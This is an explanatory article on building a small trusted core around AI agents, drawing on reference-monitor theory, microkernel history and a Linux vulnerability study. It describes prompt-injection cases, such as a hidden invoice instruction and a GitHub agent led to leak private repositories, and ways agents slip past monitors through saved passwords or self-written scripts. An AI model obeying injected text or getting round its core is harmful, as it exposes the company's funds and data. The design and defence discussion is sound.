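# A small, rarely changed trusted core for AI systems, with new capabilities kept outside it

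## What a trusted core is, and what the proposal claims

A trusted core is the small part of a computer system that sets and enforces limits on what every other part may do. Everything outside the core is the periphery. Computer scientists worked out this division in the 1970s for machines that many people shared. Researchers now apply it to AI agents, which are AI models running in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as calling a tool, receives the result and chooses again. The proposal is to keep permissions, logging and the power to stop the system in a simple core that seldom changes. New capabilities go into isolated parts in the periphery, and the system's safety does not depend on those parts behaving well.

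### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle its supplier invoices. The agent reads the accounts inbox, matches each invoice to an order and arranges payment. Most of what the staff would call "the AI" belongs to the periphery: the model, the prompt describing the job, the tools that open attachments and search the order database, and the memory where the agent keeps notes from one day to the next.

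The core contains a permission check (whether this agent may pay this supplier), a payment limit of, say, €2,000 per invoice and €10,000 per day, a log that the agent cannot edit, and a stop switch for the staff. Only the core can reach the bank. A payment request from the model consists of a payee, an amount and an invoice number. The core looks up the payee on a list of approved accounts, compares the amount with both limits, writes the request and the outcome to the log, and sends the payment or refuses it. The core never reads the email. Because it only compares a few values, it can be simple, but it cannot tell whether an invoice is genuine.

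The email is dangerous because it may contain a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in text that an agent reads and may obey as if it came from its user. For example, a fraudster might send an invoice with a line in white type that gives new bank details and asks for payment today. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C attributes the weakness to how language models process text. Developers put their own instructions and the outside text into a single prompt, and the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the whole prompt, with no built-in boundary between the two. David C doubts that the flaw will ever be completely fixed, and recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. As a rule of thumb, David C suggests that when a model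 processes someone's information, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails the company cannot pay its invoices, so a model reading the stranger's email should not be able to either.

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes a monitor that can work in this way. It revokes some of an agent's tools when the agent reads untrusted content and restores them on a trusted input or in a fresh session. This would be awkward for the invoice agent because its job is to read suppliers' mail, so it would lose the payment tool with the first message of the morning. The monitor can also check each request against a list of allowed payees, which suits this agent better.

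A broader rule is least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder described in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It asks that every program and user work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. The invoice agent needs to read one inbox and request payments to known suppliers, but not to add suppliers, raise limits or open the payroll. The main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, the extent of which cloud engineers call the blast radius. Kang (2025), a solutions architect at Amazon Web Services (AWS), defines it as the maximum impact of a system failure. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares the remedy to a ship's bulkheads, which hold the water from a breached hull in one compartment. If the invoice agent's entire periphery went wrong at once, the company could lose at most €10,000 a day through the bank, all of it to accounts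 on the approved list, but that ceiling would not hold if the core went wrong.

### The reference monitor

The component that makes these checks is called a "reference monitor", a name that dates from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force. It compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the program's user may do. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could write programs to subvert the operating system from inside. An agent under prompt injection is in much the same position, because it has valid access but pursues someone else's goal.

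Anderson set three requirements for any such mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter gives no protection. The system must always invoke it, because any program allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

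GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer, met none of the requirements. The hardware had a register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that check suspended, so the machine did not always invoke its monitor. If the supervisor itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Anderson cited the number of teams that had already broken in as evidence that the system was not protected from tampering.

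If the invoice agent can write to the settings file that holds its payment limit, the core is not tamper-proof. If the agent can open a browser in which someone saved the bank password, it can pay without invoking the core. This second gap is common in agent software. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) points out that many defences check only the tools that the developer has declared, so they miss scripts that the agent writes and runs itself. Its own monitor checks file and network operations at the boundary of a virtual machine, where tool calls and the agent's scripts both appear as the same operations. *Trident* (2026) divides an agent's work among three language models, one each for the plan, the data and the policy, and runs every output through a reference monitor that is not a language model.

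### The trusted computing base

A core depends on other components. The trusted computing base is all the code and hardware whose failure could break a system's security, whether or not the designers meant to trust it. In *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) contrast it with the much larger remainder that "can misbehave without affecting security". They qualify this by saying that a broken part outside the base may still cause the system to deny access that it should have granted, but must never cause it to grant access that it should have denied. For the company, this means that a malfunctioning model can leave a supplier unpaid for a month even when the core is working correctly.

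The trusted computing base is usually larger than the part its designers would call the core. *Agent libOS* (2026), which presents a runtime for AI agents, lists the runtime's own managers, the Python interpreter, the storage system, the host operating system, and the human operator when approving a request. If a 300-line payment check runs on such a stack, its trusted computing base includes the whole stack as well as the check itself.

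Moving something out of the core does not necessarily shrink the trusted computing base. The paper *seL4* describes a microkernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembler. A microkernel is an operating-system kernel that leaves drivers, file systems and other services to ordinary programs. The designers moved the policy for allocating memory out of the kernel, which made it possible to verify that policy separately, but the paper says memory allocation is still part of the trusted computing base.

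Hempel and colleagues put the AI model outside the trusted computing base, which in their design consists of the isolation layer, the monitor and the host machine. They assume that the agent may be fully hostile. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, consider different designs and observe that in many present systems the model is a central part of the base. Without the core, only the model's tendency to ignore a line of white type would protect the bank account from the invoice agent. The model is then in the trusted computing base by default, and the proposal is essentially to remove it.

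### Trained rules and enforced rules

Leaving the model where it is and training it never to pay an unapproved account gives a weaker kind of assurance, as Christodorescu and colleagues explain. A rule learned in training holds with some probability, which depends on the input and its context, and the attacker chooses the input. The researchers imagine a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests. If each fraudulent email has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred emails succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance should be higher for a fraudster who learns from each refusal.

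The other difficulty is inspection. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that mistakes that open an unwanted access path do not show up in normal use, because normal users do not look for such paths, so someone has to read the mechanism line by line. This is easy for the payment limit, because the rule is a comparison between two numbers. A model's tendency to refuse cannot be read this way, because it is spread across a vast number of weights that also produce everything else the model does. Testers can find failures but cannot show that none remain.

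The weights also change whenever the developer retrains the model, so tests of the old version are only a rough guide to the new one, even if nobody intended to change the rule about payments. The limit in the core stays at €2,000 whichever model the company installs.

Enforced rules can still be wrong. A payment limit with an extra zero lets through the wrong payments every time, though a reviewer can find the zero. Training also remains useful. An invoice for €1,800 from an approved supplier, for goods that never arrived, passes every check in the core, and only something that can read the correspondence might notice the problem. Hempel and colleagues distinguish confinement, which means that no effect gets out until the monitor releases it, from authorisation, which means that the monitor releases the right effects. Their design guarantees confinement however the agent behaves, but it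 does not guarantee authorisation. By default, their monitor consults a language model on cases that written policy does not settle, and the model has authority only over those cases.

### Small, rarely changed, isolated

The proposal claims that the core should be small, that it should rarely change, and that its designers should isolate everything else from it. These claims are separate, since a system can satisfy any one of them and fail the other two.

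A core can be small, rarely changed or isolated from the agent without having the other two properties. A 300-line payment check is small even if developers rewrite it every week and the agent can bypass it with a saved password. A supervisor as large as GCOS III could go ten years without an edit, but that would not make it easier to analyse or harder to bypass. A virtual machine may isolate an agent well even if its host runs a huge operating system that the maker patches every week.

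Some of the claims are better supported than others. A small core is easier to inspect, and microkernel designers turned smallness into a working rule, the minimality principle, for what may stay in the kernel. Isolation follows from the requirement that the system always invoke the monitor, since the core offers no protection if an agent can reach the bank another way. Rare change has less support. It is not among Anderson's requirements or the eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder list. The best argument for it is probably an indirect one, that each edit to a core undoes part of the inspection that made people trust it, so fewer edits mean less inspection to repeat.

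Even then, the claim needs narrowing, because only the core's mechanism could stay the same for years. Engineers distinguish mechanism, the machinery that can enforce a rule, from policy, the rule it is set to enforce. Raising the payment limit to €3,000 changes only the policy, whereas adding support for a second currency to the core changes the mechanism. An agent's policy can hardly stay fixed, because different tasks need different permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent whose user asks it to comment on one issue in a software project and then to summarise that issue. The first task needs write access to a single comment box, and the second needs no write access. In *Trident*, every task comes with a new policy.

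A mechanism that stays the same for long enough may become impossible to change in practice, because other systems come to depend on its present form. Engineers call this ossification. Thomson and Pauly (2021), in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, describe internet protocols whose designers provided for later changes, but the provisions failed from disuse. They add that the ability to deploy new mechanisms can itself be critical to security, for instance when a cryptographic algorithm needs replacing. The invoice agent's core could also ossify. If forty tools rely on a payment request with exactly three fields, adding a fourth for the currency means repairing all forty, and the company may decide to keep the old core despite its faults.

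## Choosing what goes into the core

The invoice agent's core contains a permission check, a payment limit, a log and a stop switch. The company could add more, such as a filter that scans incoming email for hidden instructions, or a rule about what the agent may keep in its notes. The agent can't alter anything in the core, which is a reason to put every safeguard there. But each addition is more code to inspect, and a mistake in it could let a bad payment through. Microkernel designers have argued over the same choice for decades and have a rule for it.

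### The minimality principle

The rule comes from *On µ-Kernel Construction* (1995) by Liedtke, who designed the L4 microkernel. A concept may stay in the kernel only if moving it out, which means letting people write competing versions of it, would prevent the system from doing something it has to do. Liedtke judged this by function, so a designer cannot keep a feature in the kernel merely because it runs faster there.

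The principle separates mechanism from policy. If two versions can run side by side, the choice between them is a policy and belongs outside the kernel, which keeps only the mechanism that both versions need. For example, when a disk finishes reading a file, the hardware interrupts the processor, and the kernel turns the interrupt into a message. Everything specific to that model of disk goes into a driver, which is an ordinary program, and a different disk can have a different driver.

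Identifying senders has to stay in the kernel. A program that receives a message must be sure who sent it, and if senders supplied their own names, any program could use another's. Liedtke considered leaving this to cryptography, but encrypting every local message would have been far too slow, and programs have to trust the kernel anyway. Speed therefore influenced the decision, although it is officially not part of the principle.

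A designer could instead build several policies into the kernel and let users pick one. Liedtke's *µ-Kernels Must And Can Be Small* gives four objections: the policies contradict each other, there are too many useful ones, nobody knows which ones future applications will need, and each added policy makes the kernel larger and slower.

Liedtke concedes that nobody can prove a kernel minimal, because engineers have no agreed measure of minimality. In practice, the principle means that whoever wants to add something must justify it. Liedtke is also cautious about how much a smaller kernel helps. A kernel has to handle simultaneous events, which is hard at any size, and in Liedtke's experience the number of errors grows more slowly than the amount of code. Halving a core should therefore remove less than half of its errors.

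### Twenty years of L4 kernels

In *L4 Microkernels*, Heiser and Elphinstone (2016) reviewed two decades of the L4 family of kernels to see which design decisions had lasted, and found that minimality had. The original kernel had 6,400 lines of code, and the later seL4 had 10,200. Heiser and Elphinstone call the size essentially constant, which is roughly right for those two but not for the whole family, since Fiasco.OC had 37,600 lines. Fiasco.OC came to support most versions of the L4 interface, often several at once, which may explain some of the bulk. The counts are only loosely comparable, because Liedtke wrote the original entirely in assembler and seL4 is nearly all C.

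The interface changed much more than the size. Researchers revised it several times and wrote about a dozen kernels from scratch. Almost all of these kernels kept L4's synchronous messages, in which the sender waits until the receiver is ready, so the kernel never has to store a message. But a simple server could not wait for a client's request and a hardware signal at the same time, and on a machine with several processors, programs that could have run in parallel had to wait for each other. So designers added notifications, which are sets of flags that a program can raise without waiting. Heiser and Elphinstone admit that notifications are not strictly minimal, because programmers could imitate them with other mechanisms.

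Some of L4's original features turned out to be policies. L4 grouped programs into "clans", each with a "chief", and redirected every message that crossed a clan's border to the chief, which could block it. Liedtke had written that clans were not part of the minimal set, but he kept them because they added only two processor cycles to a direct message. Each redirection, however, added two more messages to a round trip, and the strict hierarchy suited few of the systems that people wanted to build. Heiser and Elphinstone think clans were probably the feature that developers cursed most. Many kernels left them out, and then had no way to control which programs could send messages to which.

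A capability token is an unforgeable reference to an object together with the right to use it. In seL4, a program can send a message to a destination only if it holds a token for that destination. The kernel checks the token, and code outside the kernel determines which programs get one.

The original L4 also let programs set four time limits on a message, to guard against partners that never answered. Nobody had a good way to choose the values, and in practice programmers used only zero and infinity. Later designers replaced the limits with two yes-or-no flags.

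The scheduler, which decides which program runs next, has stayed in the kernel, even though its usual rule is a policy: the highest priority goes first, and programs of equal priority take turns. Attempts to move it out were too slow, incomplete or suited to only one kind of application. A later version of seL4 moves part of scheduling out of the kernel. According to the seL4 project's release notes, this version represents processor time as a budget for each period, which one program can pass to another. The change added about 15% more code, according to slides from the project.

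So L4's history supports a small core but not an unchanging one. According to slides by Heiser (2015), the number of system calls (the requests a program can make of the kernel) fell from about seven in L4 to about three in seL4. A program written for the original L4 could not run without changes on seL4, which no longer has clans, time limits or the old way of addressing messages.

### The hourglass theorem

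Leaving things out of a core limits the programs that run on top of it. *On the Hourglass Model* (Beck, 2016) analyzes this limitation for layered systems in which everything above must go through one shared layer to reach anything below. Engineers draw such a system as an hourglass with the shared layer at its waist. The best-known waist is the internet's basic packet delivery service, and Beck suggests that the Unix kernel's interface is another. A trusted core would also be a waist, with agents and tools above it and banks and host machines below.

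In Beck's terms, a specification states what a layer guarantees to the programs that use it. Specification S₁ is weaker than S₂ if every guarantee in S₁ follows logically from those in S₂. For any specification S, Beck then defines two sets. The set pre(S) contains every foundation on which some acceptable program could implement S, and post(S) contains every application that some acceptable program could implement using S. The theorem is that if S₁ is weaker than S₂, then

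post(S₁) ⊆ post(S₂) and pre(S₁) ⊇ pre(S₂).

The weaker layer, S₁, supports the same applications as S₂ or fewer, and it can run on the same foundations or more. This is because S₂ includes every guarantee in S₁. An application that relies only on S₁'s guarantees therefore also works on S₂, and a foundation that can deliver S₂ can also deliver S₁.

Suppose the company can choose between two cores. The weak one guarantees that it will either pay or refuse every payment request. The strong one also guarantees that the company can recall a payment within an hour. The weak core can connect to a bank, a card processor or an instant-payment network, but the strong core cannot use the instant network, which does not allow recalls. Supplier payments and staff expenses can be built on either core. Refundable deposits need the strong one, because the seller must receive them at once and the company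 may take them back.

Which core is better depends on whether the company needs the deposits. Beck calls a specification minimally sufficient if it supports every application on a list of necessary ones and no strictly weaker specification does. The company should take the weak core unless deposits are on the list, in which case it needs the strong core and has to give up the instant network. Beck considers choosing that list the most consequential step in the design, and the theorem doesn't help with it. Liedtke's principle has the same gap, because its result depends on which functions count as required.

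A weaker core can sometimes support as many applications as a stronger one. *Exposed Buffer Architecture* (2022) points out that changing a layer's strength can leave one side of the hourglass unchanged. If sellers could wait an hour for their deposits, a tool in the periphery could hold each payment for that hour and drop any that the company cancelled. The weak core would then support all three applications, and building recalls into it would lose the company a foundation without adding an application.

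Beck's theorem is about a layer's reach, not its safety. "Weak" describes what the specification guarantees, and the code that implements a weak specification can still be a million lines long and faulty.

### Sorting the parts of an AI system

Before applying the minimality principle to the invoice agent, the company has to state its requirements. Suppose it requires that nothing in the periphery can pay more than the staff have allowed or pay anyone they have not approved, and that the staff can see what the agent attempted and halt it. The company then checks, for each part, whether these requirements would still hold if that part moved to the periphery, where an attacker might control it.

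Caller identity has to stay in the core, for Liedtke's reason. If two agents share a core and each identifies itself, an agent allowed only to read orders can claim to be the one allowed to pay. In seL4, a capability token can carry a badge, which the kernel delivers with each message to identify the sender. The permission check also has to stay in the core, but the list of approved suppliers is a policy that staff can edit without changing the check. The list still needs protection, since an agent that could add a supplier could pay anyone. The program staff use to edit it is therefore part of the trusted computing base, even though it is outside the core.

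To enforce the spending limit per invoice, the core only has to compare two numbers, but for the daily limit it has to keep a running total. If each payment tool kept its own total, two tools could spend €10,000 each. The core then has the same problem as L4's scheduler. If three agents each request the last €2,000 of the day, the core needs a rule for who gets it, and even "first come, first served" is a policy. The company could mostly avoid this problem by giving each agent its own daily budget, much as seL4 now does with processor time.

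The log and the stop switch both divide fairly cleanly into parts inside and outside the core. The core has to write the log, because an agent that wrote its own entries could leave some out. Several programs outside the core can search the log and raise alarms in different ways. The core also has to refuse all further requests after a stop, but a person or a monitoring program can decide when to stop.

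A content filter belongs outside the core. The company can run two competing filters at once, and if both miss a hidden instruction, the payment limits still hold. The filter would no longer belong outside if the company also required that emails never reveal a confidential price, because a core that only compares a few values cannot enforce that rule.

The agent's memory can mostly stay outside the core too, since keeping notes is an ordinary service. But if agents working for different customers share one store, the core has to keep their notes apart. Similarly, the L4 kernel keeps programs out of each other's areas of the computer's memory and leaves most of the memory management to ordinary programs.

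### AgentKernel's larger core

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts content filtering and memory inside the core. It describes an operating-system layer for agents, with a mandatory kernel between the agent and its model, tools and storage. Everything passes through four stages before the model reads it. The kernel labels the text with its source and a level of trust, then searches it for known attack phrases. Next, a small language model looks for manipulation attempts, and a final detector checks the conversation so far for attacks spread over several turns. The kernel also labels each item in the agent's memory and controls who can retrieve it.

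Zou and colleagues favour this partly because many existing safeguards run as libraries in the same process as the agent, so a compromised agent can skip them. Checks at the level of files and network connections cannot recognise an attack, because a hidden instruction in a tool's reply is well-formed data, and writing a file looks the same whether the agent's reason was sound or came from a poisoned note. Such a note can also influence the agent many sessions later, so they want labels that follow a piece of text from the inbox into memory and on to any action based on it. They expect operators to give agents more tools and richer inputs once the agents cannot get around the controls.

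Memory labels are one example of how this enlarges the core. Suppose that in one session an agent handles a user's preference, which is trusted and public, a private email, which is trusted and secret, and a web page, which is untrusted and public. A simple rule would mark everything from the session as untrusted and secret, which is safe but makes most of the memory unusable. AgentKernel instead labels each note according to the sources that support it. This keeps more of the memory usable, but the kernel now has to determine where an idea came from, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who makes sources harder to tell apart could obtain too favourable a label.

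The resulting trusted computing base includes a remote registry that issues identities, the local kernel, its interfaces, hooks in the host's operating system and the language models that act as classifiers, but not the agent's own model. Zou and colleagues say that the base is large and that they have not minimised it. They have not yet measured how well the classifiers resist attack in this role, or how much the design slows an agent down. A core like this does not meet Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse the mechanism completely. It would probably also change often, because attackers keep finding new phrases.

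A filter can be mandatory without being part of the core, which matters because a filter that the agent can skip is of little use. L4's clans were an early, clumsy way to force messages through an outside checker, and capability tokens are more flexible. The company could give its mail tool a token for the filter and nothing else, and give only the filter a token for the model's input. No email could then reach the model unfiltered, even though the core would contain no filter-specific code. The company could replace the filter every week, and a broken one could let a hidden instruction through but could not raise the payment limit.

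The labels are harder to move out of the core. A program outside it could drop a label when copying a note, so the core would have to attach the labels itself. A small core could probably apply only the simple rule that marks the whole session.

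## Evidence from operating systems that a small core limits damage

Engineers have built operating systems with both large and small cores for decades, so the two designs can be compared. Linux has a monolithic kernel, which means its drivers, file systems and network code all run in the processor's privileged mode, where each can read or change anything on the machine. In a microkernel system, these are separate programs, called servers, each with only the access it needs.

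The simplest argument for the microkernel is that less code contains fewer bugs. Published estimates range from about 0.5 to 6 bugs per thousand lines of code. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) applies the lowest figure to the 26 million lines that Linux then had, which gives 13,000 bugs. At the same rate, a microkernel of 10,000 lines, about the size of seL4, would have five. Heiser's (2018) slides on the same work use 1 to 5 bugs per thousand lines, which would give the microkernel between 10 and 50.

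This estimate treats every line as equally likely to be wrong, which probably overstates the microkernel's advantage, because some of the hardest code has to stay in it. *SoK* (Huang, Huang et al., 2024), a survey of ways to isolate drivers, reports that drivers make up 70% of Linux's source code. By its yearly counts, they account for only 814 of the 2,213 kernel vulnerabilities reported from 2014 to 2023, or 37%. On those figures, the rest of the kernel had about four times as many reported vulnerabilities per line, although people may have looked harder there.

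Moving code out of the kernel doesn't remove its bugs. Most of the 13,000 bugs would still exist in the servers, so the benefit depends on how much an attacker can do after compromising a server.

### The Linux vulnerability study

Biggs and colleagues tried to measure that benefit. They took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities rated critical in the CVE list, a public catalogue of security flaws, as of late 2017. A critical flaw scores at least 9 out of 10 for severity. Typically, it is easy to exploit and gives the attacker control of the whole system. For each flaw, they worked out what an attacker could do with it on a hypothetical operating system with all of Linux's functions running as servers on seL4.

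The target of the attack was also imaginary. It was a bug-free application that does security-critical work and needs the network, stored files and the display. Two authors rated each flaw independently, and the third settled disagreements. They assumed the worst, so if a report listed running any code as a possibility, they assumed an attacker could do it.

The raters classified each flaw using five categories: eliminated by a microkernel, eliminated only by a formally verified one (a kernel with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification), partly mitigated, unaffected, and too little information. Three flaws fell into the last category. For the other 112, Biggs and colleagues split "partly mitigated" in two by whether the attacker could do more than interrupt a service.

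| Effect of a microkernel on the flaw | Flaws | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No longer affects the application | 33 | 29% | 29% |
| No longer affects it if the microkernel is verified | 12 | 11% | 40% |
| Can only interrupt a service | 19 | 17% | 57% |
| Can still expose or alter data, but not take over the system | 43 | 38% | 96% |
| No effect | 5 | 4% | 100% |

One of the 33 is CVE-2015-4001, a flaw in a Linux driver for wireless USB devices. The driver calculates by subtraction how many bytes of an incoming packet to copy. An attacker can send a packet that makes the result negative, which the copying routine treats as a very large number, so it writes far more of the attacker's data than there is room for. Because the driver is part of the Linux kernel, the attacker can crash the machine or possibly run code with full privileges. On a microkernel, the attacker would gain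 control of a driver that the application never uses, and that driver would have its own area of memory and could communicate with the Wi-Fi server and little else.

CVE-2014-9803 is a memory-management flaw in the Linux kernel on some Nexus devices. A kernel divides memory into pages and records what each program may do with each page. Linux mishandled pages that programs may execute but not read, which let a malicious app gain the kernel's privileges. Only privileged code can manage these records, so a microkernel could contain the same mistake. Biggs and colleagues therefore counted this flaw as eliminated only on a verified kernel.

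Even a verified kernel would not protect against CVE-2017-0563, a flaw in a touchscreen driver. The driver needs access to a hardware connection that also leads to other chips. An attacker could use that connection to overwrite the phone's startup software, which had no digital signature to protect it, and so take control before the kernel starts.

The 96% in the table counts flaws that would no longer give an attacker the whole system, but the largest group, the 43, would still be serious. Heiser explains in *Microkernels Really Do Improve Security* (blogging as microkerneldude, 2018) that most of these were attacks on the graphics processor. An attacker who controls the screen can trick the user into typing a secret. A microkernel makes a server's flaw harmless only if the application can do without that server. The invoice agent can't do without its model, so a hijacked model is more like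 the compromised screen than the unused USB driver.

### Doubts about the study

The study assumes that the application defends itself well. For example, CVE-2015-8961 is a flaw in a Linux file system that can expose every file on the disk. If an application encrypts its files with a key that the file system never receives, an attacker can make the files unavailable but cannot read them. Biggs and colleagues admit that this is a best case and that most current applications don't take such precautions, since on Linux they have to trust the whole kernel anyway. They made the assumption because they wanted to measure the security a microkernel makes achievable.

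It also may not be possible to build the imaginary system with its servers properly isolated. Biggs and colleagues rate this threat to their results as low to medium because existing microkernel systems, such as Minix and QNX, isolate their services. Heiser acknowledged in a reply to a reader of the blog that a real system might be harder to keep modular than its designers expect, but he thought the risk was low.

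Huawei's experience suggests that the risk is higher, at least on phones. *Microkernel Goes General* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes HongMeng, a microkernel that Huawei has deployed on tens of millions of phones, vehicles and routers. Its developers first isolated every service, but to make phones fast enough they had to merge the file system with the memory manager. The merged service can reach every application's memory. Encrypting files might not protect an application, because an attacker who took over the merged service could read the key from memory.

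All the raters had co-written the paper, and Heiser had spent about 25 years improving microkernels, including seL4. The paper does not discuss this conflict of interest, but it lists the rating of every flaw, so readers can check them. Some ratings look doubtful. The text describes CVE-2015-8961 as a threat only to availability, but in the table of ratings it also threatens confidentiality and integrity. When a reader asked Heiser more than five years later why CVE-2016-7912, also a USB flaw, had a worse rating than CVE-2015-4001, he found the details difficult to reconstruct.

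A few changed ratings would not matter much, since Biggs and colleagues already allow for a statistical uncertainty of about nine percentage points. The sample is a bigger concern because 74 of the 115 flaws have catalogue numbers from just two years, 2016 and 2017.

The study also leaves out any new flaws that isolation might create. Huang and colleagues describe a new class of attack that isolation makes possible, although Heiser didn't see how a better architecture could enable one. A kernel still has to exchange data with an isolated driver. If the driver supplies a position in a list and the kernel uses it without checking, a hijacked driver can make the kernel read or overwrite the wrong memory. Huang and colleagues analysed the code of a set of Linux drivers and found an average of 33 such weak points per driver, and more than 100 in some large ones. Forcing each driver to follow its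 intended sequence of steps only reduced the average to about 28.

These drivers were written for Linux, where drivers and kernel share large, complicated data structures. A simpler interface should have fewer weak points. The invoice agent's core accepts only three short values per request and can check each one.

Later work supports the study in part, but does not rate newer flaws in the same way. Chen and colleagues attribute 90% of about 1,000 Linux vulnerabilities over four years to modules such as drivers and file systems, and say that proper isolation could prevent about 80% of them. They, too, were developing a microkernel. *Comparative Quantitative Evaluation of Kernel Hardening Mechanisms in Operating Systems* (Efremov, 2026) scored nine kernels, including Linux and seL4, on 76 protective mechanisms. Scores varied more within some types of kernel than between types, and depended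 partly on how actively developers maintained each system. The scores do not measure how much damage a successful attack would do.

### Kernel bugs found with AI

AI tools have since provided a rough check on the bug-density estimate. Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman graphed the number of vulnerabilities fixed in each kernel release (TechSpot, 2026). It was about 500 per release for versions 6.9 to 6.19, rose to about 1,000 from version 7.0 and passed 1,500 with 7.2. AI tools found most of the recent ones. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* notes that more vulnerabilities are being found, but some may have been in the kernel for years. Linux now has about 40 million lines, so the lowest density estimate implies 20,000 bugs, which no longer looks exaggerated after several releases with a thousand or more fixes each.

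The reports have also become more reliable. Willy Tarreau, a developer whom Willison (2026) quotes, says the kernel's security list was receiving five to ten a day by April 2026, most of them correct, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. Kroah-Hartman says in *LLMs and the kernel security process* that even the best models are still wrong a quarter of the time.

Most of these vulnerabilities do little harm on any one machine. Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026) estimates in *432 Linux kernel CVEs* that only about 10% concern files that a normal system uses. TechSpot reports that the vast majority are low-priority or affect obsolete drivers and features, and that maintainers have deleted a batch of old drivers rather than keep repairing them. A microkernel would make many such driver flaws harmless. It would help less with networking because most applications need the network, and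 Kroah-Hartman says networking is the main subject of the AI-generated reports.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how flaws in a large kernel can combine. Anthropic's model found many Linux flaws, including some that an attacker could trigger remotely, but Linux's layered defences prevented it from exploiting the remote ones. But when it started from an ordinary account on the machine, it gained full control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two to four flaws. For example, one flaw might reveal where the kernel keeps its data, and another might let the attacker write there.

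Flaws are easier to combine like this when all the faulty code shares the same memory and privileges. The same two flaws in separate servers should not be enough to control a microkernel. Carlini and colleagues also expect that defences that only make an attack tedious will become weaker, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly. They expect hard barriers to remain useful, which favours isolation if the core enforcing it is sound.

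### The case for large kernels

A large kernel needs less switching than a microkernel. When a program asks Linux to read a file, the processor switches into privileged mode and back again. On a microkernel, the request goes through the kernel to a file server, and the reply comes back the same way. This takes four mode switches instead of two, plus two switches between the program's memory and the server's.

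Message passing in microkernels was slow in the early 1990s. Heiser and Elphinstone report that a one-way message typically took around 100 microseconds, and designers started moving services back into the kernel. Some researchers argued that microkernels were inherently slow. Biggs and colleagues blame performance problems for failures such as IBM's Workplace OS, a microkernel system they call a $2 billion debacle.

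In 1993, Liedtke's L4 cut the time per message to 5 microseconds, making it 10 to 20 times faster than other microkernels of its day. By 2013, seL4 took between 0.09 and 0.35 microseconds, depending on the processor. This later gain came mostly from faster hardware, since the number of processor cycles per message changed little, from 250 on the original L4 to between 188 and 316 on seL4.

Fast messages did not completely settle the dispute, because modern devices send so many. Chen and colleagues counted an average of 41,000 messages a second on phones with every service isolated, about 70 times as many as on routers. These would take 4.1 seconds of processor time every second at 100 microseconds each, but about 13 milliseconds, or 1.3% of one processor, at 0.32 microseconds each.

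HongMeng was still too slow, for other reasons. The file system and the memory manager kept duplicate records of the same data. Services also had to go through the kernel whenever they used a capability token to update a shared record, which made one common memory operation 3.4 times slower than on Linux. Huawei merged the file system and the memory manager on phones, gave some trusted services weaker isolation, and let others update certain kernel records directly.

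In Huawei's tests, 30 popular apps started 17% faster on average on its own kernel than on a version of Linux already tuned for its phones. Custom scheduling contributed to the speedup, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of kernel design. Some operations remained slower than on Linux. Copying a running process took about four times as long, and creating a thread took about twice as long.

Missing software may be a bigger obstacle than speed. QNX is widely used in cars and embedded systems, but Chen and colleagues say that it left the phone and tablet market because of limited compatibility and performance. *Bridging Academia and Industry* (Shen, Elkaduwe and Swamy, 2024) describes what a vehicle operating system based on seL4 needed besides the kernel, including servers, a driver framework, libraries, development tools and test suites. Heiser concedes that anyone who wants full Linux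 compatibility has to use Linux.

Huawei needed more than 700 drivers for phones and vehicles, and estimated that rewriting them would take over 5,000 person-years. Instead, it runs Linux drivers, mostly unmodified, in an isolated server that provides the parts of Linux they depend on. HongMeng's core has 90,000 lines of code, about nine times as many as seL4, and its other services total more than a million.

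Speed should matter much less for an AI agent. A model often takes seconds to choose an action, so spending a few microseconds checking a payment would make no noticeable difference. Compatibility could be harder, because a company may already have dozens of tools that access its bank account or inbox directly. Huawei's approach to drivers suggests that the company could keep these tools by running each one unchanged in an isolated environment and routing its requests through the core.

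## Enforcing an agent's permissions from outside the agent

Routing every request through the core only helps if the core can determine which requests to allow. Most software decides by identity, so an agent that logs in with a credential can use everything the credential covers, whether or not its current task calls for it. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes a failure of this approach on GitHub, where programmers keep code in public and private repositories. An agent reading the issues posted on a public repository came across one with instructions to copy data from private repositories into a public proposal. The agent did so, because its credential covered every repository.

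Under a capability system, a program starts with no access and can use only the objects it has been given tokens for. Alhindi used capability tokens to give AI agents their permissions, with seL4 as the trusted core, and tested how much a hijacked agent could still do.

### How a capability token works

The seL4 kernel keeps each program's tokens in a table of numbered slots, in memory that no program can reach. Each slot is either empty or holds one token. Two programs can hold tokens for the same object with different rights, according to seL4's *Capabilities* tutorial for programmers.

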